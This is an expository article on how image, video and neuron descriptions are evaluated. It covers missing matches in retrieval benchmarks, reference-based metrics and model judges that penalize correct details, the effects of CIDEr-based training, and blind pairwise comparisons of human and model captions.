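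A stronger system can also identify more items from the same descriptions. In *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, Dutta and Kanungo (2026) gave four systems 1,000 human captions from Flickr30K. For each caption, the systems ranked the original photograph and the 24 photographs with the most similar captions. Gemini Embedding 2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all ranked the original first for 79 to 80 percent of captions. Amazon Nova 2 did so for 67 percent, possibly because they ran it in a general-purpose mode instead of the one meant for image search. The captions were identical, so the 13-point gap between Nova 2 and Gemini comes entirely from the systems and their settings.

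At least one of Gemini and GPT-4.1 ranked the original first for 877 of the 1,000 captions, and both failed on the other 123. The caption is most likely at fault in those 123 cases, but they need to be checked by hand. Dutta and Kanungo point out that a caption may plausibly describe one of the other candidates, in which case the test would count a reasonable answer as an error.

### One correct answer for a caption that fits many

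The same problem affects the standard COCO retrieval benchmark, in which a model searches 5,000 test photographs for the one that matches each caption. Only the photograph the caption was written for counts as correct. "A herd of zebras standing together in the field" fits many COCO photographs, but a model that ranks a photograph of a different herd first gets no credit at R@1. In the reverse task, finding captions for a photograph, only the photograph's own five captions count as correct.

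Checking every combination would mean judging about 125 million image-caption pairs. Parekh and colleagues narrowed the search by finding photographs with similar captions, then had people rate how similar the photographs were and how well one photograph's caption matched the other photograph. They did the same with pairs of captions attached to similar photographs. They collected ratings from 0 to 5 for 267,095 pairs, including caption-caption and image-image pairs, and averaged five ratings for each. Counting image-caption pairs that averaged at least 3 as matches raised several models' recall at k by only 1 to 3 percent.

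*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found far more matches by searching for them directly. Chun and colleagues took 1,332 captions and 1,261 photographs from the COCO test set and had five retrieval models propose their top five matches for each. Workers then judged 43,200 of the proposed pairs on a four-step scale from "100% YES" to "100% NO". Chun and colleagues counted pairs rated in the top two steps as matches and added the matches from Crisscrossed Captions.

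| | Original COCO labels | Crisscrossed Captions | ECCV Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images for the 1,332 captions | 1,332 | 1,895 | 11,279 |
| Matching captions for the 1,261 images | 6,305 | 8,906 | 22,550 |

The final set has 8.5 times as many matching images per caption as COCO and 3.6 times as many matching captions per image. On average, the original labels cover only 13.8 percent of the images that workers accepted for a caption. The workers also accepted 96 to 97 percent of the original pairs they saw, so the captions were nearly always true of their own photographs, but they were also true of others.

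Many of the matches in these counts must fit less well than the original, as one would expect when "Partially YES" counts as a match. If the typical caption fit eight photographs equally well, even a perfect reader would put the original first for only about 14 percent of captions. BLIP's R@1 on the original benchmark is 73 percent, averaged over both directions.

Having several correct answers also allows a more informative measure than recall. Chun and colleagues use mAP@R, where R is the number of correct items for a query. For each correct item in the top R results, they calculate the share of results up to and including that position that are correct, then add these shares and divide by R. With eight correct images, a model that gets only the first position right scores 12.5 percent on mAP@R but 100 percent on R@1. A model that gets only the first position wrong scores 66 percent on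 mAP@R but zero on R@1. People whom Chun and colleagues asked to compare such lists strongly preferred the second kind.

The new labels and the new measure change how models compare. All figures below are percentages averaged over both directions.

| Model | R@1, original labels | R@1, new labels | mAP@R, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 73.1 | 91.0 | 40.5 |
| VSRN | 46.7 | 81.5 | 42.3 |
| CLIP (large version) | 46.4 | 72.2 | 28.0 |
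| PCME | 38.0 | 74.8 | 37.1 |

With the new labels alone, BLIP's lead over VSRN falls from 26 points to 9, and PCME moves ahead of CLIP. VSRN passes BLIP only when the measure changes too.

The new ranking of the models is less well established than the large number of missed matches. Chun and colleagues showed that the choice of models that propose matches can shift the ranking, and used five different ones to limit the effect. These included VSRN, a version of PCME and a smaller CLIP, but not BLIP. Workers may therefore never have seen a good match that only BLIP would find, and BLIP would get no credit for it.

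In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) avoided this problem by labeling the top ten results of every model they compared. They gave six models 100 captions each from SVO-Probes, a dataset with short captions such as "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle". The models' first result was correct for 10 to 13 percent of captions by the benchmark's labels and 64 to 80 percent by human labels, so every model was still wrong on at least a fifth of the captions. On COCO captions, where the new labels came from a model judge, the range rose from 22–65 percent to 40–76 percent.

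Captions that describe an absence can make the problem worse, because many photographs lack any given object. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in NegBench, a benchmark with automatically generated captions of this kind, many images match a caption but are not labeled as correct.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (Weng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of how often a COCO caption also fits a similar photograph. The study paired each of 5,000 photographs with the caption of a similar one, and two annotators judged a sample of 400 of these pairs. In results weighted to the full set, both annotators called the new caption wrong for 61 percent of photographs, and at least one did for 66 percent. Neither annotator rejected the new caption for the remaining photographs, about a third of the set.

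Weng and colleagues also ran 22 retrieval models on the sampled photographs with their original captions. The median R@1 was 56.0 percent on photographs where both annotators had rejected the swapped caption and 39.4 percent on the rest, where the swapped caption was more often acceptable. Some of the photographs in the second group may be harder for other reasons, but the gap is in the direction expected if models lose credit for choosing captions that also fit.

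## How a flawed or partial reference produces a wrong score

A retrieval benchmark marks a fitting caption as wrong if nobody has listed it as a match. The same problem occurs when a program or a model judge (an AI model that rates descriptions) compares a written description with a reference. Details that are true of the picture can count as errors because the crowd worker who wrote the reference left them out.

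### The arithmetic of omitted details

Suppose a model's description of a photograph makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true. The reference contains nine of the true claims and neither of the false ones. A grader that accepts only claims in the reference will report an accuracy of 45 percent, when the real figure is 90 percent. Another model writes only "a man outdoors". The reference contains both of those facts, so this description scores 100 percent.

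More generally, let a be the true accuracy, q the share of the true claims that the reference also contains, and f the share of the false claims that it also contains. Then

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × f

Errors in the reference affect f. If one of the model's two false claims is that a woman's boss is scolding her, and the worker made the same guess, f is 1/2 and measured accuracy rises to 50 percent. Omissions affect q, and they probably hurt the scores of long descriptions most, because a model that keeps adding details eventually adds ones that a worker would not have mentioned.

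Measuring coverage as well helps only partly. Suppose the reference makes 12 claims. The last column below is the harmonic mean of measured accuracy and measured coverage. All figures except the counts are percentages.

| Description | Claims | True | In the reference | Measured accuracy | Measured coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 17 | 29 |
| Close to the reference | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
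| Detailed | 20 | 18 | 9 | 45 | 75 | 56 |

The vague description now ranks last, as it should. But the middle description is the detailed one with its two errors and nine of its true details removed. Removing only the errors would raise the combined score from 56 to 60. Removing the nine true details as well raises it to 86, so most of the improvement comes from leaving out true details.

Metrics that count words behave similarly. In *Describing like Humans*, Wang and Chan (2019) varied the reference "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". Adding "in red soccer suits" cut the CIDEr score to 50 percent of its maximum, although everything in the reference was still there. Removing the grass-covered field cut it to 48 percent, so adding a detail lowered the score about as much as removing one.

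Video researchers have met the same obstacle. *Vript* (2024) rejects short reference captions for measuring hallucinations, which are false statements in a model's description, because these captions omit many objects and actions. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) lists a related unsolved problem. When a model mentions a detail that the reference lacks, the model may have invented it or correctly noticed it.

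### Correct details marked as hallucinations

*VideoRefer Suite* (2025) introduced VideoRefer-Bench, which tests how well models describe a chosen person or object in a video. GPT-4o compares each description with a reference and gives four scores, nominally from 1 to 5, for describing the right subject, its appearance, and its changes over time, and for avoiding hallucinations. GPT-4o doesn't see the video, so a flawed or partial reference can lead it to give a wrong score.

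In *Describe Anything*, Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined their own model's results on the hallucination part. In their example, the reference describes a man with short black hair and a black jacket who stands on the left "as if reporting news". Their model, DAM, described the man's stubble, a denim shirt with rolled-up sleeves, and how he clasped his hands and later opened them while speaking. GPT-4o gave this description a 1 for hallucination because the reference did not mention the gestures and expressions. Lian and colleagues say that those details are correct, and that DAM often predicts correct details missing from the reference.

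Lian and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and their example isn't entirely clear-cut. The reference describes a black jacket where DAM describes a denim shirt, so at least one description may be wrong about the clothes. Lian and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and GPT-4o's explanation doesn't mention it.

The benchmark's other results give more support. Higher is better in every column, and averages below 1 imply that the judge also gave zeros.

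| Model | Appearance | Changes over time | Avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elysium | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3.59 |
| Artemis | 1.34 | 1.39 | 2.90 |
| DAM | 3.30 | 3.03 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 3.11 | 2.43 |
| Ferret | 2.38 | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| DAM, after training on related videos | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.09 |

Elysium got the best hallucination score of all the models, but its descriptions were about as vague as "a man outdoors", with almost nothing about appearance or movement. A lack of detail doesn't guarantee a good score, since Ferret also described little and still got things wrong.

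DAM's hallucination score rose from 2.58 to 3.09 after training on descriptions of videos from the same collection as the benchmark videos. The model may have made fewer errors, or it may have learned which details such references usually include. A judge given only the reference would produce a higher score in either case.

### Why the average phrase scores well

The second mechanism needs no fault in any single reference. Suppose several workers describe a photograph of a tennis match. All of them mention a man with a racket, and each adds one true detail that nobody else mentions. Represent each caption as a vector, as CIDEr does, with weight 1 for the shared part and weight d for the worker's own detail. The cosine similarity between two workers' captions is then

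1/(1 + d²)

A generic caption containing only the shared part has a similarity to each worker's caption of

1/√(1 + d²)

For d = 1, the workers' captions score 0.50 against each other and the generic caption scores 0.71. For d = 2, the scores are 0.20 and 0.45. The generic caption scores higher for any positive d, even though every worker's caption contains everything in it and something more. CIDEr gives rare words extra weight, which makes d larger for the details that set a photograph apart. Researchers can test for the extreme form of this problem with a constant baseline, which gives every item the same generic description, and check whether the score drops.

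A false caption can score higher than a true one if its wording is closer to the references. In *FAIEr*, Wang, Yao and colleagues give an example where the references describe a man on a motorcycle, and one reads "A man riding on the back of a motorcycle". They invented the false caption "A girl riding on the back of a horse", which got a four-word BLEU score of 0.61. A crowd worker's caption, "A dirt path with a young person on a motorbike", scored almost zero. METEOR, ROUGE and SPICE also gave the false caption a higher score, though the difference was small for SPICE.

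### Good human captions with low scores

The best evidence on whether such examples matter comes from Kasai and colleagues' hand ratings, the source of the fire hydrant example. They used a scheme they call THumB to rate captions for 500 COCO test images. Each image had one caption by a crowd worker and four by different models, shuffled so that raters did not know where each came from. Four of the researchers did the rating. One scored all the captions for an image, and a second checked the scores and changed them where necessary. A third went over 100 captions and changed no scores.

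A caption's total is the average of its accuracy and coverage ratings, minus small penalties for poor English, wordiness and offensive or subjective remarks about people. The CIDEr and BLEU scores below are multiplied by 100. Both metrics compared all five captions with the same four references, which excluded the human caption being tested.

| Source of the caption | Accuracy | Coverage | Total | CIDEr | BLEU (four-word) |
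|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 26.2 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 33.3 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 32.3 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 31.6 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 28.4 |

Raters preferred the human captions for both accuracy and coverage, with the larger gap in coverage. The human caption had the best accuracy and the best coverage, counting ties, on 327 of the 500 images, compared with 180 for VinVL-large. Yet the human captions ranked last of five on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and fourth on CIDEr and SPICE. On COCO's public leaderboard, which uses different images and forty references for each, human captions ranked about 250th by CIDEr.

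One model's caption, "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street", got a CIDEr score of 139.2. Another model wrote "spraying" instead of "spewing" and got 205.2, though raters scored the two captions the same. A crowd worker's fuller caption got only 120.5.

Kasai and colleagues found careless captions among the COCO references, so they replaced the human caption for the 13 percent of images where it would have scored below 4 in total. They wanted to measure a person making a reasonable effort, but they didn't replace the models' low-scoring captions, which weakens the comparison. The human lead over VinVL-large probably holds anyway. If the replacements scored like the other human captions, the discarded ones would have to average about 2.2 to erase that lead.

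The CIDEr gap also depends on which models are compared. Unified-VLP and both VinVL models had been trained to raise their CIDEr scores, which may account for much of their lead of up to 30 points over the humans. Up-Down had not, and it scored almost the same as the humans despite much lower ratings. So even without that training, CIDEr did not score the better captions clearly higher.

Wang and colleagues found the same reversal with three older models. They paired human captions for 5,000 COCO images with captions from each model, which gave 15,000 pairs, and BLEU and ROUGE scored the models higher on average. However, they assumed that the human captions were better and did not have anyone rate them. The problem extends to long video captions. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU did no better than chance at separating captions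 that reviewers accepted from those they rejected.

A low score for human captions is therefore not evidence that the references are bad. The human captions in THumB came from the same pool as the references and were rated highly by people who looked at the photographs, so the fault lay in the comparison between texts. In the VideoRefer-Bench example, the reference lacked the details, and even a perfect comparison between texts could not have confirmed them. Only someone who checks the captions against the picture can tell the two problems apart. Both can also occur together, since a caption may describe a photograph well and still omit much of what another writer could correctly mention.

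### What models learn from these scores

The errors matter more when developers train models to raise the score. In the usual method, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes captions for training images and a program scores them against the references, typically with CIDEr. Training makes a caption more probable if it scores higher than the model's default caption for that image.

*Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2022) compares three kinds of model with and without CIDEr training. The versions without it had only learned to imitate human captions. The table shows how the results changed from imitation to CIDEr training. Vocabulary is the number of different words in the captions for 5,000 test images, and R@1 is a percentage measured with a retrieval model.

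| Model | Vocabulary | CIDEr × 100 | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | 689 → 445 | 110.7 → 117.4 | 19.0 → 16.3 |
| UpDown | 878 → 577 | 109.2 → 122.7 | 21.8 → 21.1 |
| Transformer | 935 → 753 | 112.2 → 127.7 | 26.5 → 26.6 |

All three vocabularies shrank as CIDEr rose. Discrimination fell clearly for Att2in but hardly at all for the Transformer. Even so, the CIDEr-trained Transformer wrote the same caption for four different photographs and never used words such as "docked" that would have told them apart. Human captions scored 88.4 on CIDEr in this test, well below every model.

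Wang and Chan found a similar loss of variety when they drew ten captions per image from each model. One model trained on CIDEr alone wrote almost the same sentence all ten times. The human captions had the largest vocabulary, although there were only half as many of them.

It's less clear how much of this comes from CIDEr and how much from reinforcement learning. Honda and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model only for words it generates. Those are mostly common words, so rare words become rarer still. But the choice of reward matters too. When Luo and colleagues added a reward for discrimination to the CIDEr reward, one model's count of distinct captions rose from 2,640 to 3,235, and to 4,471 when they gave the new reward more weight.

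Honda and colleagues also showed that the loss is easy to reverse. They gave the Transformer one more round of training on human captions, with extra weight on words it had neglected. Its vocabulary grew from 753 to 1,776 words and its R@1 rose from 26.6 to 32.5 percent, while its CIDEr score fell from 127.7 to 103.1. Crowd workers who compared captions for 50 images found more characteristic detail in the new ones. They rated the new captions about the same as the old ones for correctness (4.45 against 4.42 out of 5) and fluency (4.84 against 4.83).

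### When a language model compares the texts

Using a language model as the judge should remove much of the penalty for unusual wording, but not the penalty for details that the reference lacks. GPT-4o, the judge on VideoRefer-Bench, parsed DAM's sentences well enough to list gestures they described, but it wrongly counted those gestures as invented.

A judge without the picture has to treat unmentioned details in some way. It can count them as false, which gives the 45 percent in the first example. It can also ignore them and deduct only for contradictions, but then it misses errors about anything that the reference leaves out. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, give a formula for this risk. If a picture contains N facts, the reference covers m of them and a model's k errors fall on facts at random, the chance that the reference exposes none of the errors is

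(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … (k factors)

If the reference covers 12 of 40 facts and the model makes the two errors from the first example, the chance that both errors fall outside the reference is 28/40 × 27/39, or 48 percent. In that case, the judge would report an accuracy of 100 percent instead of 90. Real errors are not random, so the 48 percent is only a rough guide.

Ignoring unmentioned details still seems to be the better choice for training. Lu and colleagues trained a captioning model with a judge that penalizes contradictions and omissions, normally after checking them against the image. In one version, the judge saw only the two captions. The model's average on CapMAS, a benchmark for detailed captions, still rose from 77.9 to 81.0, nearly as much as with the image (81.5). On a second benchmark, the gain was 60 percent as large as with the image. A model can therefore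 learn a good deal from comparison with a reference, although these references came from another captioning model and not from crowd workers. The reward also led to long captions, which averaged 1,511 words for the final model, trained with the image-checking judge, against 372 for GPT-5.4.

A judge that is given the picture can account for true details missing from the reference, but only if its instructions let it use the picture. One judge in *AnyCap Project* (2025) is given the video frames, but its instructions cap the quality score at 1 out of 4 if a brief or detailed caption is more than 30 percent longer or shorter than the reference. A model that correctly describes twice as much as the reference would therefore score at most 1.

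Scores for coverage, meaning how much of the image a caption describes, are harder to fix than scores for accuracy. *BalCapRL* (2026) checks a caption's accuracy against the image but measures its coverage against the reference, and *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts a fact as missing only if a human-written caption contains it. If the model and the human writer both overlook a rainbow in the image, neither method penalizes the omission.

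Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, give credit for correct extras by adding them to both sides of the coverage fraction:

coverage = (matched claims + correct extras) / (reference claims + correct extras)

The detailed description from the first example has 9 matched claims and 9 correct extras, so its coverage becomes 18/21, or 86 percent. Its accuracy, now checked against the image, is 90 percent. Its combined score rises from 56 to 88, slightly above the nine-claim description, which stays at 86.

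The reference still matters under this rule because it determines which omissions count. Ye and colleagues tested their metric against human ratings of 500 captions, changing only the source of the references. The metric's correlation with the ratings was 0.66 using detailed human-written references, 0.65 using references by GPT-4o, and 0.55 using short COCO-style captions.

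## When model descriptions are compared directly with human ones

Grading against a reference is reliable only when the reference is at least as good as the descriptions being graded. Suppose the references are right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no facts about a set of pictures. A model that gets all 100 right agrees with the references on only 90. A model that repeats their ten mistakes and gets the rest right agrees on all 100, so the less accurate model gets the highest possible score.

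A faulty reference can still rank models correctly. Suppose a third model also gets 90 facts right, but its mistakes are independent of those in the references. It agrees with the references on about 82 facts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so it still ranks below the perfect model. The ranking fails when a model shares the references' mistakes, and models trained on crowd-written captions probably share many of them.

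Someone has to look at the item and judge both descriptions to determine whether a model's is better than the human reference. In 2021, raters in Kasai and colleagues' study still preferred crowd workers' captions to those of all four models tested. Models have since matched or surpassed human descriptions in several such comparisons, though not for every kind of description.

### From votes to a ranking

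The usual method is blind pairwise comparison. A rater sees the item and two descriptions in random order, without knowing who wrote them, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Raters can therefore rate a model's description above the human one, which is impossible when the score is similarity to the human description.

Choosing between two descriptions is also easier than grading one. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, first asked annotators to grade long descriptions from 1 to 5. Most descriptions covered the main content of the image, so annotators struggled to settle on a grade and often disagreed. The team then switched to having annotators compare two descriptions at a time.

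If there are only two sources of descriptions, the share of votes is the result. With more sources, a raw share can mislead, because some sources may have faced weaker opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each source i a strength s_i and assuming that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so each gap in strength is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The gap between A and C is then 0.81, and the model predicts that A would beat C 69 percent of the time, although nobody has compared A and C.

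Now suppose raters do compare A and C, and A wins only 60 of 100. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the program picks the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. These give A a 57 percent chance against B, B a 57 percent chance against C, and A a 63 percent chance against C. The win rate predicted from two sources' ratings can therefore differ from the result of comparing them directly, because the ratings also depend on how each did against other sources.

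Researchers often convert strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a lead of about 70 points.

### Automatic captions for 3D objects

One of the first large comparisons in which model descriptions did better than human ones involved 3D objects. *Scalable 3D Captioning with Pretrained Models* (Luo, Rockwell and colleagues, 2023) describes Cap3D, a system built from existing models. It renders an object from eight angles, and the captioning model BLIP2 writes five captions for each view. CLIP picks the caption that best fits each view, and GPT-4 combines the eight chosen captions into one.

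Workers on a crowdsourcing platform wrote the human captions, using the same eight views and some sample captions. The team banned workers who did poorly and deleted their captions. Raters then compared the human and model captions for 22,000 objects, giving 36,000 responses. The retrieval figures below come from a sample of 5,000 objects.

| | Crowd workers | Cap3D |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters (%) | 37.8 | 52.3 |
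| Cost per 1,000 objects | $87.18 | $8.35 |
| Captions per day | 1,400 | 65,000 |
| Finding the image from the caption, R@5 (%) | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Finding the caption from the image, R@5 (%) | 18.5 | 34.7 |

The retrieval model was ViLT, which Cap3D does not use, so its scores are a fairer test than CLIP's would be. They suggest that the Cap3D captions also distinguish their objects from others better than the human captions do.

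On the smaller sample, raters preferred Cap3D by a narrower margin, 46.1 to 37.0 percent. Luo and colleagues also tested captions that BLIP2 wrote from a single front view. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means a tie with Cap3D, these averaged 2.87 and the crowd captions 2.86. The samples were different, but workers who saw all eight views seem to have done no better than a 2023 model that saw one. The human captions often had little detail, as one would expect from people describing objects for no particular reader.

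Luo and colleagues also compared the captions without using votes. They trained Point-E, a model that generates 3D objects from text, on either Cap3D or human captions for the same 30,000 objects. CLIP matched the generated object to the right text 10.4 percent of the time after training on Cap3D captions and 8.2 percent after training on human ones, compared with 6.0 percent before either. Results for a second generator, Shap-E, were mixed, and its training was unstable.

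In another comparison in the same paper, Luo and colleagues took 3D models of Amazon products, mostly furniture, removed all color and texture, and asked workers to describe only the geometry. Raters preferred the human descriptions to Cap3D's by 47.3 to 41.4 percent.

The workers' instructions and samples were about structure, but BLIP2 had only been captioning pictures as usual. The researchers therefore changed its prompts, asking first what the object was and then about its structure and geometry. Raters preferred the new captions to the human ones by 50.2 to 44.0 percent. The model had not changed, so much of the earlier human lead probably came from the difference in instructions. Such differences can skew any comparison between people and models.

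### Carefully written descriptions of photographs

Crowd captions of 3D objects are fairly easy for a model to beat. Cheng and colleagues compared descriptions by 14 models with stronger human ones from DOCCI, a dataset of photographs collected for research and described by people at length and in detail.

The annotators were graduate students who worked on language processing, including Cheng and three co-authors. Their guidelines were to reward accuracy and coverage, penalize hallucinations heavily, and imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person. They cast 6,522 votes between October 2024 and February 2025, averaging 142 seconds per vote.

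Cheng and colleagues gave 400 comparisons to different annotators and found agreement of 0.782. When ties counted as a separate verdict, agreement was 0.81 for the most unequal pairs of sources and 0.62 for the most evenly matched. They attribute the disagreement to different views about which parts of an image matter, rather than to mistakes.

The table shows the ratings of the top eight sources and the lowest one, with the human texts' results against each.

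| Source | Rating | Comparisons with the human text | Won by the human text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1171 | 83 | 51 |
| Human (DOCCI) | 1142 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1141 | 61 | 55 |
| InternVL2-26B | 1139 | 76 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1130 | 82 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1105 | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1037 | 60 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1016 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 638 | 68 | 99 |

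Cheng and colleagues conclude that leading models match or surpass people at this task. The evidence that they match people is stronger than the evidence that they surpass them. GPT-4o's rating is 29 points above that of the human texts, which on the chess rating scale corresponds to an expected win rate of 54 percent against them. Yet the human texts won slightly more than half of their direct contests with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was rated higher because it beat other models more often. For example, it beat GPT-4o mini 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the human texts.

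Raters compared each pair only about 60 to 90 times, so each percentage has a standard error of five or six points. Across all 362 comparisons with the five strongest models, the human texts won about 51 percent, which is a more stable figure. So by early 2025, raters had no clear preference between careful human descriptions and those of the best models. If such a model's description differs from a DOCCI reference, there is no longer much reason to presume that the reference is better.

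One reason is that human writers miss things. Cheng and colleagues give two examples in an appendix. In one, a person described a puppy lying by a tree with a bone and a red leash. GPT-4o also mentioned part of a house in the background and said that the leash was attached to the puppy's collar. In the other, a person described a yacht in front of a large blue building but missed the posters in the building's windows, which GPT-4o mentioned.

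These examples are meant to show GPT-4o's strengths, so they can't show how often people miss details. Even here, the human description of the yacht mentions large nets hanging between metal columns, while GPT-4o's mentions only "tall metal structures".

The models also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. GPT-4o described a dog sitting on someone's lap as a person with a dog's head. GPT-4o mini mistook a row of tomato slices for five painted shields.

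### Comparisons from 2026

GPT-4o is an old model now, and much smaller models can write long descriptions that people prefer to human ones. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Expert annotators compared its descriptions with those of three other models and with the PixMo references, without being shown the source of each description. For each PixMo reference, three people describe the image aloud, and a language model turns what they said into a written text.

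The annotators rated RubiCap above the PixMo references and all three other models. It won 70 percent of its comparisons overall and 61 percent against a model ten times its size. RubiCap and the larger model also named specific things that the annotators did not see in the human descriptions, such as the brand behind a logo. People sometimes left out names that are hard to pronounce or transcribe, such as "6ix9ine", perhaps because they spoke their descriptions. But people were better at counting objects.

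*MONET* (2026) reports votes on captions for 5,000 images, in which longer captions by Gemini and InternVL3-8B got higher ratings than the images' original captions. This is weaker evidence about references, because the original captions may not have been written to describe the images to a stranger.

People still have an advantage in some short descriptions. In *NOBODY Was There*, Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) asked people and models for a one-sentence best guess at what might be happening in a scene. When the image had nobody in it, 22 open models still mentioned a person in 48.8 percent of captions. People made the same unwarranted inference in 12.5 percent of theirs.

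In one study, 46 people made 10,670 choices between a caption by Qwen3-VL-8B and the human caption most similar to the other human captions of the same image. On images without people, the odds that they chose the model's caption were about a third as high when only that caption mentioned a person as when neither did.

Madinei and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to these choices to estimate how often raters would prefer a given caption to the typical human one. The estimate was 40.4 percent for captions by Qwen3.5-9B and 43.0 percent for human captions in general, which suggests that people were still slightly better at this task. The estimate depends mainly on what the captions mention, with length held equal, and the model predicts individual choices only moderately well.

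Madinei and colleagues easily narrowed the gap by training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,844 pairs of captions. In many pairs, one caption mentioned an absent person and the other did not. After training, the share of the model's captions that mentioned absent people fell from 64.8 to 10.1 percent, and its estimated win rate rose to 43.7 percent.

Some evaluations of the strongest models no longer include human descriptions. Lu and colleagues compared their captioning model with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others on 500 images, using the five models' captions as references for one another. For each pair of captions, a model judge listed facts that one caption lacked or got wrong. An automatic filter removed obvious errors from these lists, and people checked the remaining items. Because the comparison included no human captions, it doesn't show that the five models describe images better than people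 do.

### Length, missed errors and preference

Annotators may prefer long, polished text. Cheng and colleagues found that always picking the longer description would match 58.5 percent of their annotators' votes. Some of this preference is probably legitimate, because a longer description can cover more of the image. The figure was 67.2 percent for the most unequal pairs of sources and 52.1 percent for the closest ones, so length seems to matter less when the sources are closely matched. GPT-4o's descriptions were also the most similar in length to the human ones, so length is a poor explanation for its result against them.

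The objection is stronger against Cap3D, whose captions were typically longer than the human ones. Its retrieval results don't depend on raters' taste, but extra detail improves them too. Madinei and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the model's caption to the length of the human one.

Polish can also make readers like a description less. Huang and colleagues' annotators disliked one model's long captions, which were full of headings and nested bullet points, and found that the model hallucinated more as it added detail.

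A more serious worry is that raters miss errors. A description loses votes for a false detail only if someone notices it, and fluent models make errors that sound plausible. Gemini 1.5 Pro described a clock as showing about 1:53 when the time was about 1:07. Cheng and colleagues caught this error, but a rater who does not read the clock would probably count the time as a useful detail. Madinei and colleagues included ten trials with completely irrelevant captions to catch inattentive raters, but those are much easier to spot than a wrong time.

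Judges can still disagree when asked only about accuracy. In *CANINE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had judges compare human and model descriptions of 100 video frames of people walking with a robot guide dog. Four judges rated each model's descriptions for accuracy alone. Where they had a clear preference, they were unanimous on 82 to 85 percent of frames. But Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.32 to 0.55.

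Even a perfectly attentive rater has to combine accuracy, coverage and readability into one vote. A description with one false claim can beat a fully accurate one if it covers much more. That may be a reasonable choice for a reader, but the false claim would make the description a worse reference, so winning a vote isn't enough reason to use it in place of the human one.

For each skill a benchmark measures, the reference must be at least as good as the descriptions it grades. Annotators preferred RubiCap's descriptions to the PixMo references overall, but they found people better at counting. A benchmark for counting objects could still do better with the human references, but one for recognizing logos probably could not.

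## Neuron descriptions: a dataset on which one generic word wins

A neuron in an image-recognition network computes a number called its activation, which is high for some parts of some images and low for the rest. A neuron description is a short phrase for what makes the activation high, such as "the legs of animals". Researchers use these descriptions to find out what a network has learned to detect, because a large network has too many neurons to study by hand. Judging whether a description fits a neuron is much harder than judging whether one fits a photograph, which anyone can do by looking.

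### Sixty thousand human descriptions

Researchers usually get human descriptions by showing people the images that most activate a unit and asking what the images have in common. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did this for about 20,000 units from seven networks. For each unit, they took the 15 images with the highest activation and highlighted the regions where the unit was active. Three crowd workers each wrote one sentence summarizing everything in the highlighted regions. The workers had passed a short test and earned $0.08 per description, or about $9.60 an hour.

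The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, has about 60,000 descriptions. These are the descriptions of three of the units:

| One worker | Another worker | A third worker |
|---|---|---|
| the legs of animals | legs of birds and animals | upper portion of animal legs |
| objects that are in pairs | the edge of two round things next to each other | two of the same object next to each other |
| chains, poles and animals | long, thin objects | brown snakes |

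The workers agree about the first unit. All three may be right about the last one, even though their descriptions differ, since chains, poles and snakes are all long and thin.

Hernandez and colleagues used the dataset to train a model called MILAN, which writes descriptions of new units. For a set of highlighted regions E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

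Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. The subtraction favors specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0005. "Animals" is the likelier phrase for these regions, but MILAN chooses "splashes of water" because it scores −1.01 and "animals" scores −1.70.

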